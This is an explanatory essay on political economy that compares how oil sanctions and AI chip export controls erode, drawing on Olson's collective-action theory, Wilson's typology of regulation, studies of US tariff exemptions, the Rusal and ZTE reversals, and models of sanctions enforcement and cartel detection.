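# Concentrated and diffuse interests in breaking oil sanctions and AI compute controls

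## The two cases and the argument that compares them

Oil sanctions are restrictions that governments place on trade in another state's oil, usually to cut that state's income. AI compute controls limit who may obtain advanced AI chips (the processors used to train and run large AI models), the tools to make those chips, or the computing power they supply. Other compute controls limit how much of that power a developer may use in training. Both oil sanctions and compute controls deprive somebody of profitable business. An actor's cost of restraint is the profit or advantage it gives up by keeping a restriction. An actor, whether a state or a firm, defects when it goes against a restriction that others expect it to keep.

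One argument for expecting controls on AI compute to weaken sooner than oil sanctions is that the interests opposed to compute controls are more concentrated. Many states, traders and buyers gain from breaking oil sanctions, while limits on AI compute fall on a few very large firms with political influence and great weight in the stock market. On this argument, those firms will press governments for relief until they get it. The argument has some force, but it depends on how the two kinds of restriction work, and they work rather differently.

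### How oil sanctions work

The simplest oil sanction is an import ban, in which a government forbids its own residents to buy the sanctioned country's oil. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union banned imports of seaborne Russian crude and refined products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says the EU bought €71 billion of Russian oil in 2021 and that about half of Russia's oil exports went to the EU.

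Russian oil still kept flowing because, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute, most oil travels by sea and a tanker can go to another port. Gazprom, Russia's main gas producer, by contrast lacked the pipelines to send its European volumes elsewhere. China, India and Türkiye soon replaced the European oil buyers. Expectations of an embargo had already helped to raise prices, and Russia's oil receipts reached a record.

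The G7 countries, the EU and Australia introduced a price cap in December 2022 to deal with this problem. They wanted to cut Russia's earnings while keeping its oil on the market, so they applied the cap to the services used to trade the oil. Tankers carrying crude need protection and indemnity insurance, which covers liabilities such as oil spills. Most reputable insurers are based in countries that take part in the cap or follow those countries' rules, and the participating governments forbid shippers and insurers to handle Russian oil sold above the capped price. A refinery in India, whose government has not joined, can therefore use mainstream ships and insurance only if it pays no more than the cap. Insurance is a control point here, meaning a stage of supply at which governments can stop a trade by binding a few actors. The participating states form an enforcement coalition, which imposes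 the restriction jointly and punishes breaches of it.

Russian exporters responded with a shadow fleet of tankers that carry sanctioned oil with hidden ownership or without mainstream Western insurance and services. Chatham House reports that many sail on paper certificates from obscure firms. The EU had barred 673 ships from its ports and services by July 2026, including 41 added that month, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

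The cap on crude began at $60 a barrel. In 2025 the EU lowered its own cap to $47.60 and adopted a formula that sets it 15% below the recent average price of Urals, Russia's main export grade. The Brussels Times reported in *EU lowers Russian oil cap to under $45, using dynamic pricing system* that the formula first set the cap at $44.10, from February 2026. That implies an average Urals price of about $52. Chatham House points out that if everyone kept to the cap, there would be no free price to average, and each review would push the cap lower. Instead, war in the Middle East raised oil prices, and in July 2026 the EU suspended the formula for a year so that the cap would not rise with them.

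The United States resisted the 2025 cut, so the EU lowered the cap without it. Gas Processing News' *What's in the EU's 18th sanctions package against Russia?* (2025) explains that the EU has limited power to enforce a lower cap alone because oil trades largely in dollars and US banks control the clearing of dollar payments.

Control over dollar payments also gives force to secondary sanctions, which threaten foreigners who deal with the target, whereas ordinary sanctions bind residents of the state that imposes them. Iran is the standard case. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Petroleum Exports to China and U.S. Sanctions* describes a provision of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2012 that directed the President to cut off from the US financial system foreign banks that knowingly conduct significant transactions with sanctioned Iranian banks, including Iran's central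 bank. A bank in a third country then has to choose between the Iranian payment and access to dollars. Iran's petroleum exports still reportedly reached new heights in 2024, with nearly all of them going to China. In October 2026 the United States prepared a similar threat against buyers of Russian oil, an extra 100% duty on goods from the five largest importers, but President Trump waived the duty in the same order that set it out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Trump Administration Waives New Russia Sanctions And Tariffs Under Graham Act* (2026).

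There are several lawful ways to make transactions that sanctions would otherwise block or penalise, including licences and waivers. OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, issues general licences for whole categories of transactions and specific licences case by case. A waiver sets aside a penalty, sometimes only for certain parties or for a fixed time. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Oil Sanctions Exceptions Ended* (2019) reports that eight countries could buy Iranian oil without US penalty until May 2019, under exceptions that the State Department declined to renew.

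### How AI compute controls work

The controls in force are mostly American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issued the first of them in October 2022. Becher, in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, lists the contents: licence requirements for high-performance chips and advanced chipmaking equipment, restrictions on the support US persons may give to Chinese chip development, and a wider version of the foreign direct product rule. That rule extends US licensing to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. It gives the US government leverage over foreign manufacturers, much as dollar clearing does over foreign banks.

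Companies need a licence to export chips above a performance threshold to China, but generally not to export slower ones. This gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just below the threshold. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, designed its H20 for the Chinese market to stay within the limits. The Trump administration banned that chip too in April 2025, then reversed the ban three months later.

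The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS judges applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, whereas under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its merits. A January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to sellers of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, if they meet additional security requirements, as the Associated Press reported in *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). A government can therefore permit much previously blocked trade without removing any chips from the controlled list.

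A country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make its own, but this is slower and requires specialised machines. To hinder such efforts, BIS restricted these machines in 2022 and extended the restrictions to more types of equipment in October 2023.

Two more routes stayed open for longer. Chinese companies could design chips themselves and pay a foreign manufacturer to produce them, or they could remotely use chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department moved to restrict both in November 2026. Manufacturers such as Samsung and TSMC now need a US licence to supply advanced chips ordered by Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. To curb remote use, the department also began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, as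 CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

Oil sanctions aim to stop the target from selling, while chip controls aim to stop it from buying. Much of the comparison depends on this difference because it determines which seller loses. An oil sanction hurts Russia or Iran, which has no say in the politics of the enforcing coalition, whereas a chip control hurts an American company that can lobby the government that wrote the rule.

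### Limits on AI training

Chip export controls are measures against a rival. BIS justified the 2022 rules as a way to slow China's development of advanced military and surveillance systems, and the rules don't limit the size of the models American companies can train. Under an international agreement to limit AI training, the parties would restrain themselves as well as each other. The burden would fall directly on AI developers, whereas export controls affect chip sellers first.

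No binding limit of this second kind appears to exist at the start of December 2026, though there are proposals. On 30 November OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, with a first threshold that depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and gave the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for an outright legal prohibition, and Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts. Martin and Kelly (2026),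 in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and independently audit constraints on the most advanced AI development.

Governments have made little progress on any of this. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by the following year. The same article describes the agreement that Trump and leading technology executives signed in September as mainly self-regulation. UN talks on autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject, had ended two days earlier with a decision to keep talking until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping of China did agree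 in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from their meeting contains the agreement ("SI" is another name for AI). Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Any claim about how fast international training limits would erode is therefore a forecast, whereas the export controls already have a record to examine.

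### Three forms of erosion

Erosion of enforcement means that a restriction stops less of the forbidden trade or activity over time. It takes three forms.

Evasion is erosion in which people break or get around a rule while it stays in force. An example is a shadow-fleet tanker carrying Russian crude priced above the cap.

Relaxation is erosion by lawful change, such as a waiver, licence, exemption or repeal. For example, in October 2026 OFAC issued General License 135, which permits trade in Russian diesel, including imports into the United States, until April 2027 (Legal 500, *OFAC Update*, 2026).

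Non-enforcement is erosion in which the rule stands but the authorities stop detecting or punishing breaches. Clear examples are hard to find because an agency is unlikely to announce that it has stopped looking. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible example, an alleged 18-month gap in which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without export licences. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that such sales need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Trump administration officials dispute that there was a gap. The sales were a case of non-enforcement if the requirement applied all along and officials let them pass, but of evasion if the old wording did not cover the subsidiaries and the buyers used this to get around the rule.

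Relaxing a restriction makes its effect harder to measure. Once a government licenses a trade, that trade is no longer forbidden, so a regime could look perfectly enforced while it stopped less and less. A fair measure compares what the regime stops with what the restriction covered at the start.

### The argument and its premises

An interest, meaning a gain or a loss, is concentrated when so few actors share it that at least one would pay for political action even if the others paid nothing, and diffuse when so many share it that none would.

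1. The gains from breaking oil sanctions are spread over many actors, and so are a diffuse interest.
2. The costs of restraint on AI compute fall on a few firms, and so are a concentrated interest.
3. A few large losers obtain political relief more easily than many small ones.
4. Relief of that kind weakens a regime faster than scattered evasion does.

The conclusion is that AI compute controls would erode faster than oil sanctions, but all four premises are disputed. The first two do measure both cases on the same scale, because an actor that keeps a rule gives up what it would gain by breaking it.

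Energy sanctions also involve concentrated interests. EU governments could agree their July 2026 package only after Greece won an exemption that lets one of its shipping firms keep carrying Russian liquefied natural gas from the Arctic, according to diplomats cited in AFP's *EU locks in oil price cap in new round of Russia sanctions* (2026). In oil, the US Treasury has extended a waiver that lets a single Hungarian refiner, MOL, import Russian crude by pipeline until March 2027, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *U.S. Treasury extends sanctions waiver for Hungary's MOL to import Russian crude*. Sanctioned oil may also have few buyers. Chatham House judges that China could absorb all of Russia's oil exports if it wished.

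The AI firms are divided. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. A firm that asks for limits on all firms may still be hurt by them, but it is less likely to use its influence to seek relief.

The evidence on whether lobbying worked is mixed, even within one article. Eastland and Ford write in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Trump decided to allow H200 sales after intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. They also write that Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied unsuccessfully for freedom to ship AI hardware to China. By their account, the companies won an exception but failed to get the restriction lifted.

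Premise 4 may be the least secure. In its favour, a licence can open a whole category of trade in a day, and nobody has to buy old tankers or set up shell companies first. Against it, a licence usually carries conditions or an end date, and the government that granted it can revoke it. Once the owners of a shadow fleet have paid for the ships, the fleet keeps operating whatever the sanctioning governments decide.

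The small number of AI firms could also support the opposite conclusion, because a few firms are easier to watch. An official who wants to know where advanced chips go can begin with the order books of two American designers and a couple of manufacturers. After the November 2026 rule, Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited by Korea JoongAng Daily. The EU, by contrast, has had to find and list hundreds of tankers with obscure owners. The oil price cap supports the same point. Because China stayed out of the coalition, Chatham House observes, the cap has had to be enforced through the concentrated markets for shipping and insurance, and Russian exporters weakened it by moving their cargoes to ships outside those markets.

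Monitoring chipmakers does not catch all evasion, because chips change hands after the first sale and a data centre in a third country can rent them out to anyone. Still, having few firms makes it easier for the industry to lobby and for the state to monitor it. There should therefore be less evasion in a concentrated industry but more relaxation of the rules, and which regime weakens faster would depend on which effect is larger.

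## Why a few large losers organise better than many small ones

Premise 3 is that a few large losers obtain political relief more easily than many small ones. They might be more likely to ask for relief, or more likely to get it when they ask. There is a standard theory about who asks, and some fairly good data from US trade policy on who gets relief when they ask.

### Olson's argument

The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if all its members are rational and agree on what they want. Political relief is often a collective good, which every member enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it. If a government lifts an export ban, a company that spent nothing on lobbying can export again just like the company that paid for the campaign. Each member therefore does better by letting the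 others pay, and if they all reason this way, nobody pays.

The severity of this problem depends mostly on the size of the group. Olson calls a group privileged when its interest is concentrated enough that at least one member would pay for the whole effort alone. A group with a diffuse interest is latent, meaning it is so large that no member is noticeably affected by whether any other contributes. In intermediate groups, nobody would pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is contributing. Olson makes no firm prediction about whether these groups will cooperate, but they need some kind of agreement before they can.

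As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a handful of members are less likely to have enough at stake to act for the rest, and organising everyone becomes harder. But a group with very unequal stakes is more likely to act than a group of the same size whose members are all alike, because its largest member may gain enough to make acting worthwhile. The smaller members then free-ride, which Olson calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

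Large groups can organise if they compel people to join or offer members something that outsiders don't get. Olson calls these rewards and penalties selective incentives, and uses the American Farm Bureau as an example. Farmers who joined got priority help from a government-funded adviser, and by 1921 the national federation had 466,000 members. An agreement then limited how much advisers could help the bureau and its members. Membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even though the bureau was winning popular farm legislation. Olson concludes that the farmers had been paying for the advice, and that the lobbying was a by-product.

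Most industries can manage without such devices because they have so few firms. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members.

A company that is alone in having a particular political interest is what Olson calls a "group of one". It has nobody to free-ride on, so it hires lobbyists much as it would buy any other service. This matters for sanctions and export controls because some relief from them goes to a single named company. The US waiver for the Hungarian refiner MOL, for example, does nothing for a refiner in another country that would also like Russian crude. A member of a large, diffuse group might therefore lobby hard for a private exception while nobody in the group lobbies for repeal, so the free-rider problem protects the general rule much more than it prevents exceptions.

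### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that relief from a restriction is worth $10 billion a year to an industry, and that a $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of relief by one percentage point. Counting only one year of relief, the campaign is worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, to the industry as a whole, which is five times its cost.

If the industry consists of four equal firms, each expects to gain $25 million from the campaign. Any one of them would pay the full $20 million, because it would still expect to come out $5 million ahead. The other three would get their $25 million without paying, but that doesn't change the paying firm's decision.

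Now suppose that the industry consists of 10,000 equal traders. Each expects to gain $10,000 from the campaign, so none will spend $20 million on it alone. They could split the bill at $2,000 each and all expect to be $8,000 better off. But if the campaign's effect is proportional to its budget, one trader's $2,000 raises the chance of relief by only one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Relief is worth $1 million to that trader, so the expected return on the $2,000 is one dollar.

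In general, a firm will pay alone if

*s* × *p* × *V* > *C*,

where *s* is the firm's share of the benefit, *p* is the increase in the probability of relief, *V* is the value of relief to the whole industry and *C* is the cost of the campaign. With the numbers above, the firm needs a share of more than 20%. Four equal firms therefore form a privileged group and six do not. One firm with 30% of the market would pay even if thousands of tiny competitors held the rest.

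The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If relief lasted three years instead of one, the required share would fall to just under 7% (ignoring discounting), and a group of up to 14 equal firms would be privileged. Firms therefore have less reason to lobby for a licence that the government might revoke next year than for a repeal.

Even the four firms lobby less than would be best for them as a group. Suppose spending a second $20 million would raise the probability of success by another half a percentage point. That increase is worth $50 million to the four together but only $12.5 million to each, so none would spend the $20 million without an agreement to share the cost. The example also assumes that firms know how much their lobbying changes the probability, which no real company does.

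### Wilson's table

Olson's argument applies to people who would gain from enforcing a restriction as well as to those who lose by it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson considered both groups in his 1980 book on the politics of regulation. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982) summarises how Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are each concentrated or widely spread, and named the kind of politics he expected from each combination. The table below lists Wilson's four names and shows where oil sanctions and chip controls fit.

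| | Costs concentrated | Costs diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits concentrated** | Interest group politics | Client politics: relaxing chip controls; a waiver for one oil refiner |
| **Benefits diffuse** | Entrepreneurial politics: imposing chip controls | Majoritarian politics: imposing or lifting oil sanctions as a whole |

Chip controls appear twice because Wilson's scheme classifies changes of policy, as Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*. When the US government imposes a chip control, a few companies bear the cost, while the hoped-for benefit, national security, is spread over everybody. When it relaxes the control, those companies gain and the public bears whatever risk results. Wilson calls this second situation client politics, and it is the easiest for lobbyists because the public has little reason to organise against them.

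If premise 1 is right, oil sanctions as a whole remain a case of majoritarian politics in both directions, although a waiver for one refiner is client politics.

In both cases, the benefits of enforcement are spread across many people. If chip controls slow China's military use of AI, very many people are slightly safer, but no company earns revenue from it. Cutting Russia's or Iran's oil income has similarly diffuse benefits. Ukraine, however, has enough at stake to press for tough sanctions on Russia whatever anyone else does, and rival oil exporters may sell at higher prices when sanctions take effect. Still, the two regimes differ mainly in how their costs are distributed, as premises 1 and 2 claim.

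The table has some weaknesses. DeLong mentions an objection by Schuck, another reviewer of the book, that often nobody knows in advance how costs and benefits will fall. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, makes the deeper criticism that politics itself shapes who bears the costs and who gains, so the distribution can't be treated as an independent cause. For example, the size of Nvidia's loss from chip controls depends on rules and exceptions that Nvidia has lobbied over. The chapter therefore sorts issues by whether supporters and opponents are effectively organised. Under that scheme, four chip companies that failed to organise would count for no more than 10,000 unorganised traders.

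### Evidence from tariff exemptions

The best firm-level test of premise 3 comes from the tariffs the United States imposed on Chinese goods starting in 2018. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) let companies request exemptions for particular products, and it granted about 13% of the nearly 53,000 requests they filed between 2018 and 2020. USTR's stated criteria included the harm the tariff would do to American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to "Made in China 2025", the Chinese government's plan to lead in high-tech manufacturing.

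*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analysed 7,015 of these requests, all from publicly traded companies or their subsidiaries. USTR approved 14.6% of them. The paper measured lobbying and campaign donations in the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs, so that the spending was less likely to be an attempt to escape them. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying spending, relative to the company's assets, was associated with a 2.15 percentage point higher chance of approval. The same increase in donations to Republicans, who controlled the executive branch, was associated with a 3.94 point higher chance, and in donations to Democrats with a 3.40 point lower chance.

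Those are large effects when only one request in seven succeeds, but their overall effect on the scheme was modest. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending produced a net 94 extra approvals, on top of about 930 that companies would have received anyway. The lobbying estimate is also less secure than the donation estimates, since it loses statistical significance in models that control for the company's home state. One official criterion mattered more than all the political spending. Products on the Made in China 2025 list were 67 percentage points less likely to get an exemption, a figure so large because USTR almost never approved them.

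The same researchers examined 14,671 requests for exemption from US tariffs on steel and aluminium and found no relation between political spending and approval. They attribute this to better oversight. The Commerce Department handled those requests and posted them for public comment, and an inspector general oversaw the process. USTR ran its own scheme without congressional oversight or any right of appeal, according to Lehigh University's *Politically Connected Corporations Received More Exemptions from U.S. Tariffs on Chinese Imports*. Their explanation is plausible, but the high approval rate may also explain the result. Commerce approved almost 89% of the steel and aluminium requests in the sample, so applicants had much less need of political connections.

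Fotak and colleagues counted a company's lobbying on any subject. Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, used lobbying disclosures to identify companies that had lobbied on these particular tariffs, and matched them to all 52,746 exemption requests. Those companies were 10 to 16 percentage points more likely to get an exemption.

The effect of lobbying varied greatly with firm size. It raised the chance of success by about 4 points for small firms, which is not distinguishable from zero, but by 40 points for large firms and 45 for very large ones. These figures are for companies that produce goods. In a sample that includes service companies, the estimate for very large firms is 30 points. Among very large goods producers, however, lobbying added about 50 points for those without a Chinese subsidiary and essentially nothing for those with one.

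Eldes and colleagues think officials favoured companies with a large American footprint because they wanted to limit the damage to the American economy while granting few exemptions. They found no sign that donations to Republicans made lobbying more effective. This appears to conflict with the results of Fotak and colleagues, who tested whether donors got more approvals rather than whether their lobbying worked better.

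Lobbying may give officials useful information as well as buying favours. Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, notes that a small USTR staff had to rely on what applicants reported about themselves. A company that also pays for lobbyists gives some evidence that the tariff does it real harm. In Yan's model, this information steered exemptions towards the products where relief did most good, and the prospect of costly lobbying led the government to set lower tariffs. Together these effects reduced the total welfare loss from the tariffs by about 18%. The figure depends heavily on the model, but it is reasonable to think that some exemptions reduce the economic loss from keeping a policy in place.

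Yan's data also fit Olson's theory of who bothers to act. An exemption covered every importer of the product, so it was a collective good wherever several companies imported the same thing, and only about 9% of applicants lobbied. The approval rate was 22% for applicants that lobbied and 13% overall, but the gap varied widely between rounds of tariffs. Both rates were about 33% in the first round, while in the second they were 63% for applicants that lobbied and 37% overall.

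So large companies do seem to get more out of lobbying than small ones. This only partly supports premise 3, because the studies measure the applicant's size, not how many companies share its interest. None of them compares an industry of four firms with one of 10,000.

### From tariffs to security controls

Export licensing works similarly to tariff exemptions. Officials apply a politically chosen rule case by case and depend on applicants for much of their information. Yan says the same framework could apply to export controls.

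But if officials judged chip licences the way USTR judged tariff requests, they would reject nearly all of them. USTR almost never exempted goods that it considered strategic to China, and advanced chips are among the most strategic goods. Lobbying also didn't help large manufacturers with Chinese subsidiaries win exemptions, possibly because USTR didn't want the benefits to flow to China. That concern would apply to any sale of AI chips to a Chinese company, because the buyer benefits.

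In practice the US government has not been that strict, as its decision to allow H200 sales shows. One likely reason is that the head of a very large chip company can ask the president to change a rule, whereas the tariff applicants were thousands of companies asking an agency for exceptions to one. The chip companies also had more money at stake. Fotak and colleagues estimate that an approved exemption added about $51 million to the market value of the median company in their sample, which is small compared with the value of the Chinese market to a leading designer of AI chips.

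Tariffs and chip licences also differ in what officials need to learn from lobbying. A company can tell them a good deal about how much a restriction costs it, which is much of what they need to know for a tariff. For a chip licence, they mainly need to know what the buyer will do with the chips, which the seller may not know and has no great incentive to find out. Yan's favourable view of lobbying is therefore harder to apply to security controls.

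The steel and aluminium result is somewhat reassuring, since BIS belongs to the department that ran that scheme. But BIS generally keeps licence applications confidential, so competitors and researchers cannot check its decisions in the same way.

### Two fast reversals

The tariff studies cover thousands of small decisions. Two large decisions in 2018 and 2019, which reversed a sanction and an export ban, show that relief can come quickly and that it is hard to tell who secured it.

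On 6 April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Rusal, the largest aluminium producer outside China, because the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska controlled it. Aluminium prices jumped, and European manufacturers feared for their supplies, partly because Rusal owned a large alumina refinery in Ireland. European governments pressed Washington for relief, and Rusal's parent company, En+, hired lobbyists there. Seventeen days after imposing the sanctions, the Treasury gave Rusal's customers several more months to wind down their dealings, citing the effect on partners and allies. It lifted the sanctions on the company on 27 January 2019, after Deripaska had agreed to reduce his stake in En+ to below 50%. The House of Representatives voted by 362 to 53 to block the decision, but the Senate fell three votes short of the 60 needed.

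Rusal doesn't fit a simple contrast between sanctions and chip controls, because the sanctions on the company had concentrated losers and the US lifted them in under ten months. Allied diplomacy probably explains much of the speed, though the allies were largely speaking for their own aluminium users. In return, Deripaska gave up formal control of the company and remained under sanctions himself, so one could call the result a successful use of sanctions. Critics in Congress doubted that he had lost his influence.

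The other case concerned ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that relied on American components. In April 2018 the Commerce Department issued a denial order, which barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. The department said ZTE had lied about disciplining staff involved in illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE soon halted its main operations. On 13 May Trump announced that he and Xi were working to get the company back into business, and the next day he mentioned ZTE's purchases from American suppliers and the wider trade negotiations with China. The Commerce Department reached a settlement in June that included a $1 billion fine, $400 million in escrow and a new board, and it lifted the order on 13 July. The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final defence bill.

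ZTE's American suppliers were the kind of concentrated losers described in premise 3. But Trump said that Xi had asked him to look into the matter, and the United States wanted a trade deal with China and its help with North Korea at the time. Diplomacy explains the reversal at least as well as lobbying does. Because the suppliers and the diplomats wanted the same thing, it is impossible to tell from this case what the suppliers could have achieved alone.

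### Objections to the premise

When some large companies want a restriction lifted and others want it kept, the issue falls into Wilson's category of interest group politics, and their efforts partly cancel out. Earlier research reviewed by Fotak and colleagues found that Congress was less likely to suspend a tariff when other firms objected. In the China tariff scheme, Eldes and colleagues found that opposing comments were associated with lower approval rates in only two of the four rounds. Opposition seems to help keep restrictions in place, but not reliably. For chip controls, it would also have to come from companies with a large stake in keeping chips away from China, because companies indifferent to Nvidia's sales have no reason to spend money opposing them. An American AI developer with Chinese competitors may have such a stake.

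A scandal can also rouse a public that would never organise by itself. Wilson called one of his cells entrepreneurial because a politician or campaigner can make a career out of representing such a public, which has no lobby. DeLong reports that Wilson rejected the theory that industries generally capture their regulators, and that he was struck by how hard agencies work to avoid threats and scandal. An official who expects to be blamed if a licensed chip ends up in a weapons laboratory may refuse a licence however good the lobbyists are. The November 2026 turn in Congress over chip exports may be an example of what happens once an issue becomes public.

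We would expect something like this from Olson's account. He thought industries have disproportionate power over matters that particularly affect them, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, and much less over questions that divide the whole country. The National Association of Manufacturers, which a handful of very large companies controlled, could spend up to $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop measures it opposed. Chip companies should therefore have the most influence while export licensing is a technical subject that few people follow.

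Supporters of enforcement struggle to keep up the pressure after a scandal has passed. The Grange, an American farmers' movement founded in 1867, spread across the plains within a few years but was insignificant by the 1880s. Companies affected by a control keep their lobbyists on the payroll throughout. A scandal can have a lasting effect if Congress passes a law while people are still angry, because the companies then have to win a repeal rather than just wait for the anger to fade.

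The most serious objection, at least for the comparison with oil, is that voters can get relief without organising. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* points out that politicians may serve an unorganised public if they expect it to punish them at the next election, and that this depends on whether voters can trace the harm to a decision. Drivers see the price of fuel every week and tend to blame the government for it. Politicians worried about this without any trader paying for a campaign, and governments have responded with fuel-price waivers. Hardly anyone outside the industry notices the price of AI chips that Chinese companies are not allowed to buy.

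This price pressure fades when oil is cheap. Voters then have little to complain about, and the traders are again too numerous to organise. A chip company, by contrast, has a reason to seek relief in every year that the control reduces its sales. Premise 3 is therefore more convincing for ordinary times than for an oil shock, when the diffuse losers may well get relief first.

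## How the number of firms changes the enforcer's task

According to Premise 4, political relief weakens a regime faster than scattered evasion does. Whether this is true depends partly on the officials who enforce the rule. They can watch a few large companies more easily than thousands of traders, but a government may hesitate to punish a company whose success it cares about, and may then relax the rule or stop enforcing it.

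### When enforcement hurts the enforcer's own firm

The political scientists Bapat and Kwon modeled this dilemma using game theory in 2015. A government (the sender) uses sanctions to get a concession from another state (the target). A firm from the sender's country sells in the target's market, where it competes with foreign firms. The firm would rather keep selling, so the sanctions work only if the sender is willing to stop it.

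Whether sanctions succeed depends on how much of the target's market the sender's firm holds. If the share is small, the target can replace the lost supplies cheaply and has little reason to give way. A larger share makes switching suppliers more expensive for the target, but it also means the firm has more business to lose, possibly for good if foreign competitors keep its customers. Beyond some point, the sender would rather protect its firm than enforce the sanctions. Bapat and Kwon conclude that sanctions are more likely to succeed when the firm's share is moderate.

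A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the target would have to spend $100 million to replace each percentage point of the market that the sender's firm holds, and the concession would cost it $3 billion. The target then gives way only if the firm's share is above 30%. Suppose also that the sender values the concession at $6 billion, policing the sanctions costs $1 billion, and each percentage point of the market the sender gives up costs its economy another $100 million. The sender then enforces the sanctions only if the firm's share is below 50%.

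| Firm's share of the target's market | Target's loss if the sender enforces | Sender's cost of enforcing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | $3 billion | Target holds out, because conceding would cost more |
| 40% | $4 billion | $5 billion | Target concedes |
| 70% | $7 billion | $8 billion | Sender doesn't enforce, and the target expects this |

The upper limit depends on the firm's competitors. If nobody else can make the product, customers will probably come back when the sanctions end, and the sender gives up much less for each point of market share. At $40 million a point instead of $100 million, enforcing would cost at most $5 billion even if the firm had the whole market, so the sender would always be willing to enforce. A firm with a 90% share and no capable rival is therefore in a different position from one with the same share and a rival that could use the extra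 sales to catch up. For chip controls, a lot depends on whether Nvidia has such a rival in China.

Bapat and Kwon also find that governments are likely to impose sanctions only when conditions don't favour success. One plausible reason is that a target that expects sanctions to be effective will give in to the threat, so nobody has to impose them. A list of imposed sanctions would then leave out many successes. Bapat and Kwon tested their model on the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data, which cover both threatened and imposed sanctions. The data end in 2005, long before the current chip controls.

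The model doesn't fit the chip controls perfectly, because their main purpose is to keep chips away from China whether or not it changes its behaviour. The point about enforcement still applies, and may be stronger, because a sender that wants a concession can stop enforcing once it gets one, whereas a policy of denial has no end point. The firm gives up sales for as long as the policy lasts.

American satellite manufacturers seem to have suffered the kind of loss the model describes. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) report in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the manufacturers' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. They attribute the fall to export restrictions, which gave foreign companies a reason to design American components out of their products. Officials who remember such a case will probably listen when a chip company warns of a similar loss.

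### What cartels know about detection

Cartels face a similar enforcement problem but have no police or courts. Their members agree to charge a high price, but each can earn more by secretly undercutting the others. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that whether a cartel survives depends mainly on how well its members can detect secret price cuts. Once they know about a cut, they can match it, and the cheat no longer gains.

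The main evidence that a seller is cheating is that it wins business it wouldn't normally get, but customers also change suppliers for innocent reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting cheating to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and instead loses 20. If each round is independent, a fair game would produce at least 20 losses in 50 rounds about 8% of the time, at least 40 in 100 about 2% of the time, and at least 400 in 1,000 almost never. The loss rate is 40% in all three cases, but suspicion becomes more reasonable as the number of rounds grows.

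Stigler used the same reasoning to calculate how much business a cheating firm could take before its competitors had grounds for suspicion. In one of his examples, 100 equal customers each have a 90% chance of returning to their usual supplier. If there are only two sellers, a cheat can increase its sales by about 4% at the other's expense without being noticed. If there are ten, it can increase its sales by about 50%, because it takes only slightly more than 5% from each of the other nine, a loss that could easily be due to chance.

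If the nine victims compare their records, the cheat's maximum gain falls to about 29%. A licensing agency can make a similar comparison if it collects sales data from every company. The companies don't need to trust each other for this to work, but some of them may still submit false figures.

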